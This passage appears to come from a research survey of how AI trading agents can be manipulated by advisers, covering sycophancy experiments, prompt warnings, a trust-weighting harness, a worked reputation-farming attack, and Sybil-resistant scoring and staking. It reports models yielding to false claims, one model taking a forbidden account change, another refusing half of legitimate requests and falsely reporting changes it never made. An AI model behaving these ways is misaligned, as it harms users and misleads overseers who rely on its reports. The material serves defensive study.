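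When Wu and colleagues' simulated customers refused to back down without a full explanation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop on airline tasks grew slightly, from 47.6% to 52.4%. In one conversation, the agent correctly refused a refund, but it gave up and transferred the customer to a human after the customer asked whether it was calling them a liar.

### Sycophancy as a suspected cause

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Many researchers trace it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues showing that people's preferences can favour agreeable answers over truthful ones.

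Robinson and colleagues suggest that this training also made models too trusting of advice. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after the training.

A tendency to please the user doesn't easily explain all of the evidence. In one experiment the adviser was a third party, and a habit of pleasing the user doesn't obviously extend to strangers. In *XYEval*, when a model openly went along with a wrong suggestion, the most common reason was that it had accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it. This accounted for 53.5–89.3% of such cases, depending on the model, while explicit deference to the user's authority accounted for 2.1–9.8%. Some agents even treated the user's idea as their own. One described a diagnosis that the user had just given it as its "gut feeling". So part of the problem may be that models fail to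 check suggestions, rather than that they try to please the user. Most of what a model reads in a task description is true, and the agents may simply have assumed that the suggestion was too.

The evidence is mixed on whether better reasoning helps models resist bad advice. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found only a weak link between how well models solved problems and how well they resisted a wrong answer suggested by the user. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the problems, but a persuasive justification for a wrong answer misled them badly. In the next experiment, however, the newest models did much better than the others.

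### Telling a correction from a manipulation

A model that gives in to liars may also be good at accepting corrections, and a model that resists liars may just be stubborn. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, designed their first experiment to separate these cases. They used exam questions that each of seven models answered the same way every time, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then challenged each answer in the same words, pushing for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong.

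Some users simply disagreed or repeated themselves. Others claimed expertise or named a textbook without saying what was in it. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

The researchers borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Let "right" be the share of conversations in which the model gives in to a user who is right, and "wrong" the share in which it gives in to a user who is wrong. Then

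- sensitivity, d′ = z(right) − z(wrong), and
- bias, c = −½ × [z(right) + z(wrong)].

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A high d′ means the model gives in much more readily to correction than to manipulation. A negative c means it gives in easily to everyone, and a positive c means it tends not to give in. For example, under claims of expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave in to 60.8% of users who were right and 6.7% of those who were wrong. Its d′ is therefore about 1.75 and its c about 0.6, which means it distinguishes the two groups fairly well and leans slightly towards not giving in.

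| Share of conversations in which the model gave in | User wrong, just disagrees | User right, just disagrees | User wrong, names an invented textbook | User right, names a real textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8% | 39.5% | 14.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% | 46.0% | 14.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 79.1% | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 86.4% |
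| Ministral 3 8B | 55.5% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 90.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.0% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, with a d′ of about 1.5 to 1.8 under every kind of pressure. Llama corrected nearly all its mistakes when the user was right, so it would look excellent in a test with only honest users, but it also abandoned nearly all its correct answers when the user was wrong.

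Citing a textbook in a challenge made five of the seven models more likely to give in, and it made four of them worse at telling who was right. None of the models could open the book, just as an agent can't check a tip's source when the user says "a friend at the exchange told me". Forceful wording had little effect overall, though it made the GPT-6 models give in less often. Models that gave in usually did so at the first challenge.

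In this experiment, the textbooks were real only when the user was right, so a model might have recognised a famous title instead of judging the claim. A model's right and wrong answers also came from different questions, which may differ in difficulty.

### Giving in on answers and giving in on actions

The second experiment put the same seven models in charge of customer accounts. Their instructions allowed them to change an account's email address only if a system message reported that the customer had entered a valid code. Simulated customers pressed for the change by claiming expertise, citing sources, appealing to what other people thought, or repeating themselves.

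Five models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never made the change without a valid code in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of legitimate requests. Llama had given in to almost every user who was wrong in the first experiment, so a model that users can easily talk out of its answers may still refuse to take a forbidden action.

This is probably because the second task was easier to judge. The model had a clear rule and a trustworthy message that showed whether the rule applied, so it didn't have to rely on the customer's word. A fund can give its agent similar rules, such as never buying on a listing rumour unless the exchange's own page confirms it. But most of what makes a tip valuable can't be judged by such a rule. Judging whether Dana's reasons for liking a token are good is more like answering the exam questions.

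The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B changed the address without a valid code in 58 of the 672 analyzed conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority. Ministral 8B refused half of the legitimate requests and, in another 20%, told the customer that it had made the change when it hadn't. If a fund's agent made similar false claims and the fund recorded trades from the agent's reports, it would score users on purchases that never took place. Basta and colleagues tested only one type of request, so the perfect scores might not carry over to less clear-cut policies.

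### What a warning in the prompt achieves

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Robinson and colleagues added two sentences telling the agent that the recommendation might be manipulative and that it should follow the recommendation only if it believed it was correct. The average solve rate rose by 18.1 points under malicious advice but fell by 15.6 points under helpful advice, because the agents also rejected advice that would have helped them. On the code tasks, the warning raised the solve rate under malicious advice by only 0.8 points.

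Wu and colleagues' general warning about misguided requests had uneven effects. It cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance drop on Terminal-Bench from 46.7% to 18.3% and eliminated Gemini 3.7 Flash's, but it barely helped either model on SWE-bench Verified. Quoting the exact bad suggestion and telling the agent to ignore it worked much better in most cases, but this requires already knowing which suggestion is bad, so the agent doesn't have to judge it. Because every added suggestion in *XYEval* is wrong, an agent that ignored all suggestions would show no drop. The benchmark therefore can't measure how much good advice a warning would lead agents to reject.

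Basta and colleagues told three models to treat insistence and claims of status only as a reason to check their answer again, and to change it only if an argument or fact survived the check. When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave in to wrong users less often with this instruction (0.7% of the time, down from 6.7%), but it also gave in to right users less often (31.9%, down from 60.8%). Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished right users from wrong ones, hardly changed, while its c, which measures its reluctance to change its answer, rose from about 0.6 to 1.4.

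Llama conceded to wrong users who claimed expertise 11% of the time, down from 97%, and to right users 38% of the time, down from 99%. It was the only model that got better at telling right users from wrong ones, and part of that improvement came from starting so close to 100%. Ministral 3B's behavior barely changed.

For the fund, a warning therefore works much like a higher bar for everyone, honest recommenders included.

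### The vigilance harness

Robinson and colleagues' other remedy, a "vigilance harness", takes the decision away from the model that reads the advice. The harness is ordinary software that prompts a model with three separate questions and combines the answers using a formula. It represents trust in the adviser as a number λ between 0 and 1, and how often the agent succeeds on its own as a fixed number τ.

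In one query, a language model extracts only the recommended action from the advice. In another, it rates that action with a value v from −1 to +1. In a third, it picks what the agent would do by itself. The last two queries don't include the text of the advice, so a persuasive argument can't influence the rating.

The software then converts the rating into the likelihood that the adviser is helpful or malicious:

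ℓ(helpful) = (1 + v)/2 and ℓ(malicious) = 1 − ℓ(helpful)

It combines these with its existing trust, using Bayes' rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P = ℓ(helpful) × λ / [ℓ(helpful) × λ + ℓ(malicious) × (1 − λ)]

Next, it moves its trust part of the way towards P. In the experiments the step size was 0.5, and a rating near zero moves trust very little:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ)

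Finally, it scores each possible action and takes the one with the highest score:

score = τ × (1 if the agent would choose it alone, otherwise 0) + new λ × (1 if the adviser recommends it, otherwise 0)

If the agent and the adviser choose the same action, the harness uses it. If they disagree, the harness uses the adviser's action only when the new λ is greater than τ.

If an agent like the fund's hides the advice when it rates a trade, a user's private information can't improve the rating. For example, Dana may truthfully report that a rival product is late, but the query that rates the trade contains only "buy this token", so the model rates it using only the information it already has.

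### What the harness gains and costs

Robinson and colleagues started trust at 0.5 and set τ to each model's measured success rate without an adviser. The harness raised the average solve rate by 36.4 points under malicious advice, twice as much as the warning did, but lowered it by 17.2 points under helpful advice.

| Average tasks solved | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
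| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| Ignoring the adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% |

With the harness, a helpful adviser adds only 2.7 points to what the agents achieve alone. The harness comes close to ignoring everyone.

The best choice depends on what share of the advisers are malicious. On these averages, an unprotected agent does best when that share is below about 32%, and an agent that ignores all advisers does best above about 39%. The harness does best only between those two figures, and the warning is never the best option. The range is calculated from results on 24 tasks, so its exact limits are not reliable. The calculation also counts every failure equally. In the example fund, a manipulated tip loses 25 times what an honest one earns, so the unprotected agent would lose its advantage at a much lower share of malicious advisers.

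The formulas explain why so much good advice is lost. A single tip moves trust from 0.5 by only v²/4, so trust then lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If τ is 0.7, the harness follows a first tip it disagrees with only if v is above about 0.89. The shopping and code tasks each involved a single decision, so every adviser was in effect new.

The results for other values of τ fit this account. With τ at 0.2, the agents obeyed every adviser on those tasks, solving none under malicious advice and all under helpful advice. With τ at 0.8, they did about as well as with no adviser. This pattern also suggests that trust reset to 0.5 for each task, so advisers could not build it up across tasks.

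### Three good tips, then a bad one

Reputation farming exploits that kind of build-up. Suppose the example fund uses the harness with τ at 0.7, a step size of 0.5 and a starting trust of 0.5, and keeps Dana's λ from one tip to the next. Dana gives three tips that the model rates at +0.8, then harmful ones that it rates at −0.5, which is close to the average rating for bad advice in the experiment. Every tip differs from what the agent would have done on its own.

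| Tip | Rating v | P | Trust afterwards | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 0.90 | 0.66 | Declines |
| 2 | +0.8 | 0.95 | 0.77 | Buys |
| 3 | +0.8 | 0.97 | 0.85 | Buys |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.66 | 0.80 | Buys |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.58 | 0.75 | Buys |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | Declines |

The fourth tip lowers the agent's trust in Dana only from about 0.85 to 0.80. That is still above 0.7, so the agent buys a token that its own model has just rated a bad purchase. It does the same with the fifth tip. If both tokens turn out worthless, the fund loses $10,000, whereas two average honest tips would have earned it $400.

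This result follows from the published formulas. Robinson and colleagues did not test it, since each of their advisers was either malicious or helpful throughout.

The agent makes this mistake because the rating affects the final choice only through the trust, which the earlier tips keep high. The harness would reject Dana's fourth tip only if its rating were below about −0.75. A developer could fix this case by adding a rule against following tips with negative ratings, but nobody has tested how much good advice the rule would block.

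The rule also wouldn't stop a harmful tip that the model rates highly. The harness depends heavily on these ratings. When Robinson and colleagues tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning protected them better than the harness. Small tokens are probably harder to judge than second-hand cars. An agent that trades badly on its own should also have a low τ, which makes it easier for an adviser to overrule. With τ at 0.5, the harness would follow any first tip rated above zero.

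The harness also never checks how a tip turned out, so Dana's first three tips don't have to make money as long as they seem good to the model.

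## Weighting users by their track record

An agent can also judge a tip by how well the same user's earlier tips turned out. The model doesn't need to be good at evaluating tokens, since prices eventually show which ones made money. Developers still have to decide how to turn these results into a trust score, and some natural formulas are easy to exploit.

### The ElizaOS formula

One published formula comes from elizaOS's *Trust Engine*, archived documentation for the ElizaOS framework. The code scores each recommender out of 100:

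score = 100 × (0.30 × success rate + 0.20 × average performance + 0.20 × consistency + 0.15 × (1 − risk) + 0.15 × recent activity)

The success rate is the number of successful recommendations divided by the total. The other four values come from helper functions and stored records that the documentation leaves out. It doesn't define a "successful" recommendation either. That leaves the success-rate term, worth up to 30 points, as the only one that anyone can work out exactly. For the example fund, it gives these results:

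| Recommender's record | Success-rate points (of 30) | Fund's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tip, successful | 30.0 | $200 |
| 40 tips, all successful | 30.0 | $8,000 |
| 40 successful tips, then a worthless token | 29.3 | $3,000 |
| 40 tips, 24 successful, average profit 4% | 18.0 | $8,000 |

One lucky tip earns as many points as 40 good ones. After 40 good tips, recommending a worthless token lowers the score by only 0.7 points out of 100 through this term, although the loss wipes out the profit on 25 of those tips. The other terms may fall by more. For instance, the recommender's average profit would drop from 4% to about 1.5%, but the effect of that drop on the score depends on the missing code.

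Scoring users by success rate also discourages some of the best honest advice. For example, buying $5,000 of a token with a 40% chance of doubling and a 60% chance of losing a tenth of its value would earn the fund $1,700 on average. But the tip would probably fail, so a recommender who cares about their score might not share it.

Developers can reduce the lucky newcomer problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. A single good tip then gives a success rate of 67% instead of 100%, while 40 out of 40 gives 98%. But recommending the worthless token still lowers the success rate by about 0.7 points. To fix that, developers have to base the score on money instead of the number of successes.

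These flaws matter because ElizaOS uses the trust score twice when deciding how much to buy. It first uses the score, among other inputs, to assess risk and set a maximum purchase, then calculates the actual purchase from that maximum and the score. *Eliza* also gives a sample trade in which swaps are refused if their trust score is below a minimum.

The archived code also lists minimum standards for tokens, including at least 100 holders and no holder with more than 20% of the supply, but the function shown doesn't check either of these. It checks for $1,000 of liquidity, a few warning flags and a separate trust value for the token. A token whose founders own 60% of the supply could therefore pass.

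Newer documentation, elizaOS's *Trust (runtime)*, describes trust scoring as a built-in feature but gives no formula. Developers can use the scores to restrict sensitive actions, such as running shell commands, to users with high trust. However, a record of good token tips is poor evidence that a user can be trusted with such actions.

### Dividing influence by past losses

Computer scientists have studied a cleaner version of the problem since the 1990s under the name "prediction with expert advice". The standard solution is multiplicative weights, and the version called Hedge would work like this in the example fund:

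1. Every recommender starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each decision, every recommender suggests a purchase, or suggests holding cash. The agent divides its $5,000 among the suggestions in proportion to their weights.
3. When the results are in, the agent gives each recommender a loss between 0 (nothing lost) and 1 (a worthless token).
4. It multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η, the learning rate, sets how strongly it reacts.

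With η at 0.3, recommending a worthless token cuts a recommender's weight by 26%. A tip that loses $200 has a loss of 0.04 and cuts the weight by about 1%, so it takes twenty-five such tips to reduce the weight as much as one worthless token does. Hedge therefore bases the penalty on the amount of money lost, which a success rate ignores.

Hedge also comes with a guarantee. After T decisions with N recommenders, the agent's total loss exceeds that of the best single recommender by at most

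√((T/2) × ln N)

The proof compares two facts about the sum of all the weights. The sum can't be smaller than the best recommender's own weight, which is e^(−η × their total loss). But it shrinks whenever the agent loses money, because the agent loses most when the people with large weights are wrong, and those are the weights it then cuts. Putting the two together shows that the agent's excess loss is at most

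(ln N)/η + ηT/8

Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) makes this as small as possible and gives the formula above. For 100 recommenders and 400 decisions, η is about 0.3.

The proof doesn't depend on why people give the advice they do, so it holds even if 99 of the 100 recommenders are manipulators who know the algorithm and coordinate their lies. Adding Sybil identities weakens the bound slowly, since N, the number of recommenders, appears only inside a logarithm. Over 400 decisions with 100 recommenders, the excess is at most 30 times the maximum loss on a single decision. With a million accounts, it is at most 53 times.

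For a small fund with $100,000, however, the guarantee offers little protection. About 30 maximum losses of $5,000 each come to roughly $152,000, which is more than the fund has. This is the worst case, and the real loss would usually be much smaller.

The excess per decision shrinks over time. It takes about 1,440 decisions with 100 recommenders, or 4,320 with a million accounts, to fall below the $200 that an average honest tip earns. At 50 decisions a year, that is 29 or 86 years. Lowering the spending limit to $500 would protect the fund from ruin, but it wouldn't shorten the wait, because the excess and the profit on good tips would shrink by the same factor.

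### What the guarantee takes for granted

Hedge is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best recommender, which helps only if at least one recommender is good. If everyone in the chat loses money, the agent may lose money too, and the guarantee will still hold.

Losses also have to be bounded. They are bounded when an agent simply buys tokens, because it can't lose more than it paid, but not when it trades with borrowed money.

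The feedback also has to be correct. Dana's pump trades look profitable on paper, so her weight would stay the same while the trades drained the fund. No choice of η can fix this, because the trades are being scored with a wrong price.

Hedge, in its basic form, also needs a suggestion from every recommender in every round and a result for every suggestion, including those the agent gave almost no money. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009), a study of false votes on recommendation sites, points out that real users rarely all vote in every round. Most of the fund's members might offer a tip only once a year.

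### A liar who waits for honest mistakes

Hedge's guarantee depends on choosing the learning rate carefully. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies what happens if a developer picks a learning rate and never changes it.

The model has two experts who predict yes-or-no events. The honest expert is right with probability μ. The malicious one knows every outcome in advance and chooses each time whether to lie. The forecaster takes a weighted average of their predictions, and its loss is the distance between this average and the actual outcome.

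Earlier work by Etesami, Kiyavash and Poor had shown that if the liar must plan every lie before the game starts, the forecaster's long-run loss is 1 − μ, the honest expert's own error rate. A liar who can react to events does better. Take μ as 0.9, start both experts with half the weight, and let a wrong prediction halve an expert's weight before rescaling. The liar can then follow this strategy:

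| Liar's share of the weight | Liar's choice | If the honest expert is right (90%) | If the honest expert is wrong (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Lie | Loss of 1/2; share falls to 1/3 | Loss of 1; share stays at 1/2 |
| 1/3 | Tell the truth | No loss; share stays at 1/3 | Loss of 2/3; share returns to 1/2 |

After each successful lie, the liar tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores the liar's influence. With these numbers, the forecaster's average loss is 11.5%, compared with 10% if it had listened only to the honest expert. Bayraktar and colleagues also proved that no strategy can push the long-run loss above 1 − μ², or 19% here.

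The cause is the term ηT/8 in Hedge's bound, which grows with every decision if η stays fixed. Bayraktar and colleagues therefore shrink the learning rate η over time, to √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t. A completely wrong prediction then cuts an expert's weight by about 90% in the first round and 11% in the 400th. With this change, even the best liar can't keep the long-run average loss above 1 − μ.

"Long-run" matters here because, over 400 rounds, their bound still allows about 24 more full losses than the honest expert would suffer, even with only two experts. In the example fund, that would be $119,000. A developer who follows their advice also has to accept that the agent reacts less and less to each new lie, even when Dana has just sold it a worthless token.

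### Advisers who want to be influential

Some recommenders don't want to harm the agent but care about their trust score, perhaps because it appears on a leaderboard. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) showed that this motive alone can make their advice worse.

Suppose the fund asks for the probability that a token will rise this week, and reduces each recommender's weight in proportion to the absolute error. If someone says 60% and the token rises, the error is 0.4. A recommender who believes the probability is 60% has an expected error of 0.48 if they say so, but only 0.40 if they say 100%. To keep the most weight, recommenders will say 100% if they think a rise is more likely than not, and 0% otherwise.

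Roughgarden and Schrijvers give an example with two experts. One is certain that an event will happen, and the other puts its probability at 49%. Their combined beliefs clearly favour the event, but the second expert does best by reporting 0%, which leaves the forecaster with a tie.

Squared error fixes this because it is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster with no other interest does best by reporting their true belief. The recommender who believes 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they claim certainty.

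Switching the score only partly solves the problem if the developer's own losses follow absolute error. A randomised form of multiplicative weights eventually does as well as the best expert when experts are honest, but Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved, under mild technical conditions, that no algorithm can do this with selfish experts and absolute error. Their best truthful method guarantees an expected loss of at most 2.62 times the best expert's in the long run. In their simulations, truthful methods also did substantially better than the standard ones.

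Hedge has a further problem because it converts losses into weights through an exponential. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues looked for methods that give experts no incentive to misreport and perform nearly as well as the best expert. Roughgarden and Schrijvers had assumed that experts care about their own raw weight, but Freeman and colleagues considered experts who care about their share of the total weight, so one expert can gain from another's loss.

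*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), which builds on that work, reports that common Hedge-type algorithms can reward recommenders for misreporting their beliefs in this setting. The distortion can be small. With squared error and η at 0.3, a recommender who believes the probability is 70% and wants to maximize their expected raw weight does best to report about 73%. Making each recommender's new share of the weight a linear function of their loss fixes this. A recommender who wants the largest expected share then needs to minimize their expected loss, and under a proper scoring rule they do that by reporting honestly.

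Freeman and colleagues derived such methods from wagering mechanisms, in which people bet part of their weight on their forecasts and those with better scores take some from the rest. They tested the methods on data from a FiveThirtyEight forecasting contest. Their guarantee covers people who think only about their weight after the next result. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses the harder case of experts who plan further ahead.

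These results can make honest but vain recommenders more useful, but they offer little protection from Dana. She wants influence only to use it up, and a scoring rule can't make honesty worth more to her than G. A similar question arises, with larger sums, when recommenders have staked money on their advice.

### The influence limiter

A manipulator may be willing to sacrifice a good reputation, but the agent can limit the damage to what that reputation was worth. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an algorithm that does this, the Influence Limiter, designed for sites that recommend films or news stories, where vendors might post false ratings.

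Two numbers set it up: n, the number of false accounts the system has to withstand, and c, the total damage that is acceptable from all of them. Translated from rating errors into money, it would work like this in the fund:

1. A new recommender starts with a limit of c/n dollars.
2. When they give a tip, the agent works out how much it would change its purchases if it fully believed them.
3. It scales that change down until the most it could lose is no larger than their limit.
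4. Once the result is known, the agent adds the profit that the change produced to their limit, or subtracts the loss.

If c is $5,000 and n is 100, each account starts with a limit of $50. If Dana's first tip is worthless, the fund loses $50 and never acts on that account's tips again. If she earns the fund $1,000 first, she can then make it lose $1,050, for a net loss of $50. With 100 accounts, she can cause at most $5,000 in net losses, however she combines them. Replacing a used-up account with a new one doesn't help her, because the new one counts towards the 100.

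The limiter also protects against copying, because it credits recommenders only for the change their own tip made. If someone else has already persuaded the agent to buy a token, repeating the tip changes nothing, so it earns no credit. Success rates lack this protection, so Dana could build up a high one by repeating other people's tips.

Resnick and Sami add that a person who wants as much influence as possible does best by being honest, since more accurate advice raises the limit faster. They acknowledge that the algorithm adjusts a person's limit for the immediate effect of a rating but not for how that rating changes the system's reaction to later ones. Dana might post a tip that barely lowers her limit but causes the agent to misread an honest tip that follows. They left this problem open and thought it more serious for recommender systems than for markets, because an attacker can often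 predict how a well-known algorithm will respond.

### The price honest users pay

The Influence Limiter is safe because it ignores most of what newcomers say, and the cost falls on honest people. If every tip from an honest recommender earns exactly 4%, and the fund has decided to accept $5,000 in total damage, their limit grows by 4% each time:

| False accounts to withstand (n) | Starting limit | Good tips before the limit reaches $5,000 | Profit the fund misses meanwhile |
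|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,000 | 42 | $4,200 |
| 100 | $50 | 118 | $18,500 |
| 10,000 | $0.50 | 235 | $42,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.005 | 353 | $65,500 |

The missed profit is per honest recommender. Real tips fall in value as well as rise, which would make the limit grow more slowly, and an honest person whose first tip was worthless would be permanently excluded.

Every hundredfold increase in n adds about 117 tips to the wait. Resnick and Sami proved more generally that a system can limit the total damage from n false accounts to c while losing an amount of information from each honest rater that is at most a constant multiple of log(n/c). They measure information by how much a rating would have improved the predictions, so the loss is roughly the extra prediction error from not listening to that rater.

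Resnick and Sami also proved that every system with this level of protection must sometimes discard about as much good advice. The proof uses attackers who guess at random. Among enough of them, a few will have excellent records by luck, as one of Dana's 64 accounts did. With about a million accounts, one should make 20 correct predictions in a row. Any system that gave a real expert full influence within those 20 predictions would also give it to the lucky guesser. If the number of false accounts is unlimited, no record is long enough to rule out luck, and they conclude that a robust system would have to ignore everyone.

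The waits in the table are impractical for a fund whose 100 members give about 50 honest tips a year, an average of one per member every two years. Even a member who gave a good tip every week would need more than two years to reach the full limit when n is 100.

A developer could shorten the wait by accepting more damage. Raising c from $5,000 to $20,000, a fifth of the fund, increases the starting limit at n = 100 from $50 to $200, and an honest recommender then needs 83 good tips rather than 118.

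### How DSybil tolerates billions of false votes

*DSybil* claims that its system can withstand an unlimited number of false accounts over time, which appears to be what Resnick and Sami ruled out. Yu, Shi and colleagues designed the system for sites such as Digg, where users voted for news stories they liked. It uses only votes in favour and treats every item as either good or bad.

Applied to tokens, with the settings the researchers recommend, it would work like this:

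- Every account starts with a trust of 0.
- If the accounts voting for some token have a combined trust of at least 1, the agent buys that token. If no token reaches 1, it buys one at random.
- If a token below the threshold turns out well, voters who had no trust share a seed of 0.5 equally. The trust of everyone who voted for it then doubles.
- If any purchased token turns out badly, the trust of everyone who voted for it halves.
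- If a token above the threshold turns out well, nobody's trust changes.

Suppose the agent happens to buy a good token that only Dana voted for. She receives the seed of 0.5, which doubles to 1. If five of her accounts had voted, each would have received 0.1, doubled to 0.2, for the same total of 1, so extra accounts gain her nothing here. She can now make the agent buy one bad token. Her combined trust is then 0.5, and she has to help again before she can do more harm.

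The rule that nobody gains trust from a token above the threshold is meant to stop people from collecting trust for obvious choices. Yu, Shi and colleagues criticise schemes that give more credit to whoever votes first, as the Influence Limiter in effect does. If an attacker can guess which story will become popular, false accounts can vote for it early and collect credit for votes that weren't needed. Yu, Shi and colleagues also reject trial periods, because an attacker can get through one by reputation farming, and votes cast during the trial help nobody if the system ignores them.

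Honest users can still lose out, because they share the seed with any false accounts that vote the same way. If 999 false accounts and one honest person vote for the same good token, each receives a thousandth of the seed. The honest person then has a trust of 0.001 and needs ten more doublings to reach the threshold alone. With a million voters, it would take 20. The number of doublings again grows as log n, where n is the number of voters.

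The guarantee is that the expected number of bad purchases is at most

(1 + 2p)/(p × f) × D × log₂(4 × (W + M)), with the logarithm rounded up

where p is the minimum share of good items on offer, W is the largest number of honest voters on any item and M is the largest number of false ones. D is the smallest number of honest, like-minded users whose votes together cover a fraction f of the good items. DSybil works well when D is small, meaning that a few very active people find most of the good things. The researchers found this in large datasets from real sites.

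In an experiment based on a year of data from Digg, only about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad even with 10 billion false voters for every story and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The share fell to about 6% if the user had been using DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to 4% if they had been using it for a month.

This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami, because M, the number of accounts voting for any one item, has to be finite, although the total number of accounts over the years can be unlimited. DSybil enforces this limit loosely by making accounts solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week once an item attracts too many votes. A million hijacked computers working all week could then support about 10 billion accounts.

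Bad recommendations also do much less harm on Digg than in a trading fund. Reading a dull story takes a minute, and a regular reader may see 20 stories a day. For the fund, suppose half of the tokens on offer are good, f is 0.6, D is 3, and no token has more than 100 honest voters. The formula then allows 200 bad purchases with up to 100 false voters, and 440 with up to a million. At $5,000 each, 200 worthless tokens would cost $1 million. If only a tenth of the tokens were good, which may still be an overestimate for memecoins, the number of bad purchases allowed would triple.

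Dana's one bad token for every good one illustrates the same point. DSybil treats one good item as making up for one bad item, which is reasonable for someone choosing news stories, but the fund needs 25 average good tips to make up the loss from one worthless token.

### What identity checks add

Track-record methods cope with Sybil identities by making every new recommender, honest or not, wait to gain influence. If the fund could be confident that each account belonged to a different person, it could plan for, say, five manipulators instead of 10,000 false accounts. In the Influence Limiter, an honest recommender would then start with a limit of $1,000 rather than 50 cents and reach the full $5,000 after 42 good tips instead of 235.

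ElizaOS's archived code has fields for each recommender's IP address, crypto wallet, and Telegram, Discord and Twitter accounts. Software could compare these to find accounts with the same owner, though the code shown doesn't. Comparing them would catch careless people, but Yu, Shi and colleagues judged that defences based on IP addresses give only limited protection against someone who controls many hijacked computers.

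Stronger checks have their own weaknesses, several of which they describe:

| Check | How a manipulator can get round it | Whom it may keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Passport or credit card | Pay other people to register | People without these documents, or who don't want to hand them over |
| Code sent to a phone | Buy cheap phone accounts | People unwilling to share their number |
| Picture puzzle (CAPTCHA) | Repost it on another website for visitors to solve | People with poor eyesight |
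| Joining fee | Pay it, if G is larger | People with only one or two tips to give |
| Computing puzzle | Use hijacked computers | People with slow or old devices |

Some systems check accounts by their friendships instead of by documents. Sybil accounts can befriend one another freely, but each link to an honest person requires that person's trust. Software can look for large groups of accounts with few links to everyone else, and accept only about as many accounts from each group as the group has outside links.

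This works less well for recommendations because so few people vote. In a network of 10,000 honest people with ten friends each, if 1% vote on any given item, there are 100 honest votes. An attacker who takes over ten honest people's accounts gains about 100 links, and so perhaps 100 accepted false accounts, enough to match all the honest voters. Yu, Shi and colleagues cite a proof that no defence based on this property of friendship networks can do much better.

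Checking documents is probably more practical for the example fund, since it has only 100 members. But it wouldn't protect the fund from a verified member who stands to gain a lot outside the fund, so it works better alongside a limit on influence than in place of one.

Checking passports may also drive away some of the most valuable recommenders. A developer who knows that a rival's product is late might lose her job if anyone connected her name with the tip. The once-in-a-lifetime pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick proposed would suit her better, but she would still start with a newcomer's limit, however good her first tip was.

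## Requiring users to stake money on their recommendations

Staking money lets the developer who knows about her rival's delay gain credibility faster than building a track record would. She puts $1,000 behind her tip, and the fund acts on it. She gets the money back unless the tip turns out to be bad, in which case she loses some or all of it, a penalty called slashing. elizaOS named the idea among its countermeasures but did not specify how large a stake should be or who decides that a tip was bad.

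### What a stake does even if nobody loses it

A stake makes extra accounts more expensive. If every account needs $1,000, Dana has to tie up $64,000 to run the 64 accounts that gave her a lucky forecaster. But she gets the money back, so she loses only what it could have earned elsewhere, which is about $61 for a week at 5% annual interest. A nonrefundable joining fee of the same size would be a far stronger barrier, but it would also cost every honest user $1,000.

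A stake also filters out idle advice, because people who repeat rumours for fun will mostly stop if they might lose money. Neither effect does much to deter someone with a lot to gain, who will stop only if they expect to lose the stake.

### How large the stake has to be

Suppose the fund slashes the whole stake, S, with probability p if a tip is manipulative and with probability q if it is honest. The second number isn't zero, because honest tips fail too. Users whose stakes survive get them back with a reward, R. An honest user breaks even on average if

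(1 − q) × R = q × S, which means R = q × S/(1 − q)

Dana makes her outside gain, G, as soon as the agent follows her tip, whether or not the fund slashes her afterwards. If she gets away with it, she collects the reward as well. The attack therefore doesn't pay if

G + (1 − p) × R − p × S ≤ 0

Substituting the reward that keeps honest users whole, and solving for S, gives

S ≥ G × (1 − q)/(p − q)

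For Dana's small pump trade, which gained her $516 at the fund's expense, the condition works out like this:

| Chance of slashing a bad tip (p) | Stake needed if q = 30% | Reward if q = 30% | Stake needed if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $602 | $258 | $581 |
| 60% | $1,204 | $516 | $929 |
| 40% | $3,612 | $1,548 | $1,548 |
| 35% | $7,224 | $3,096 | $1,858 |
| 30% | No stake is enough | – | $2,322 |

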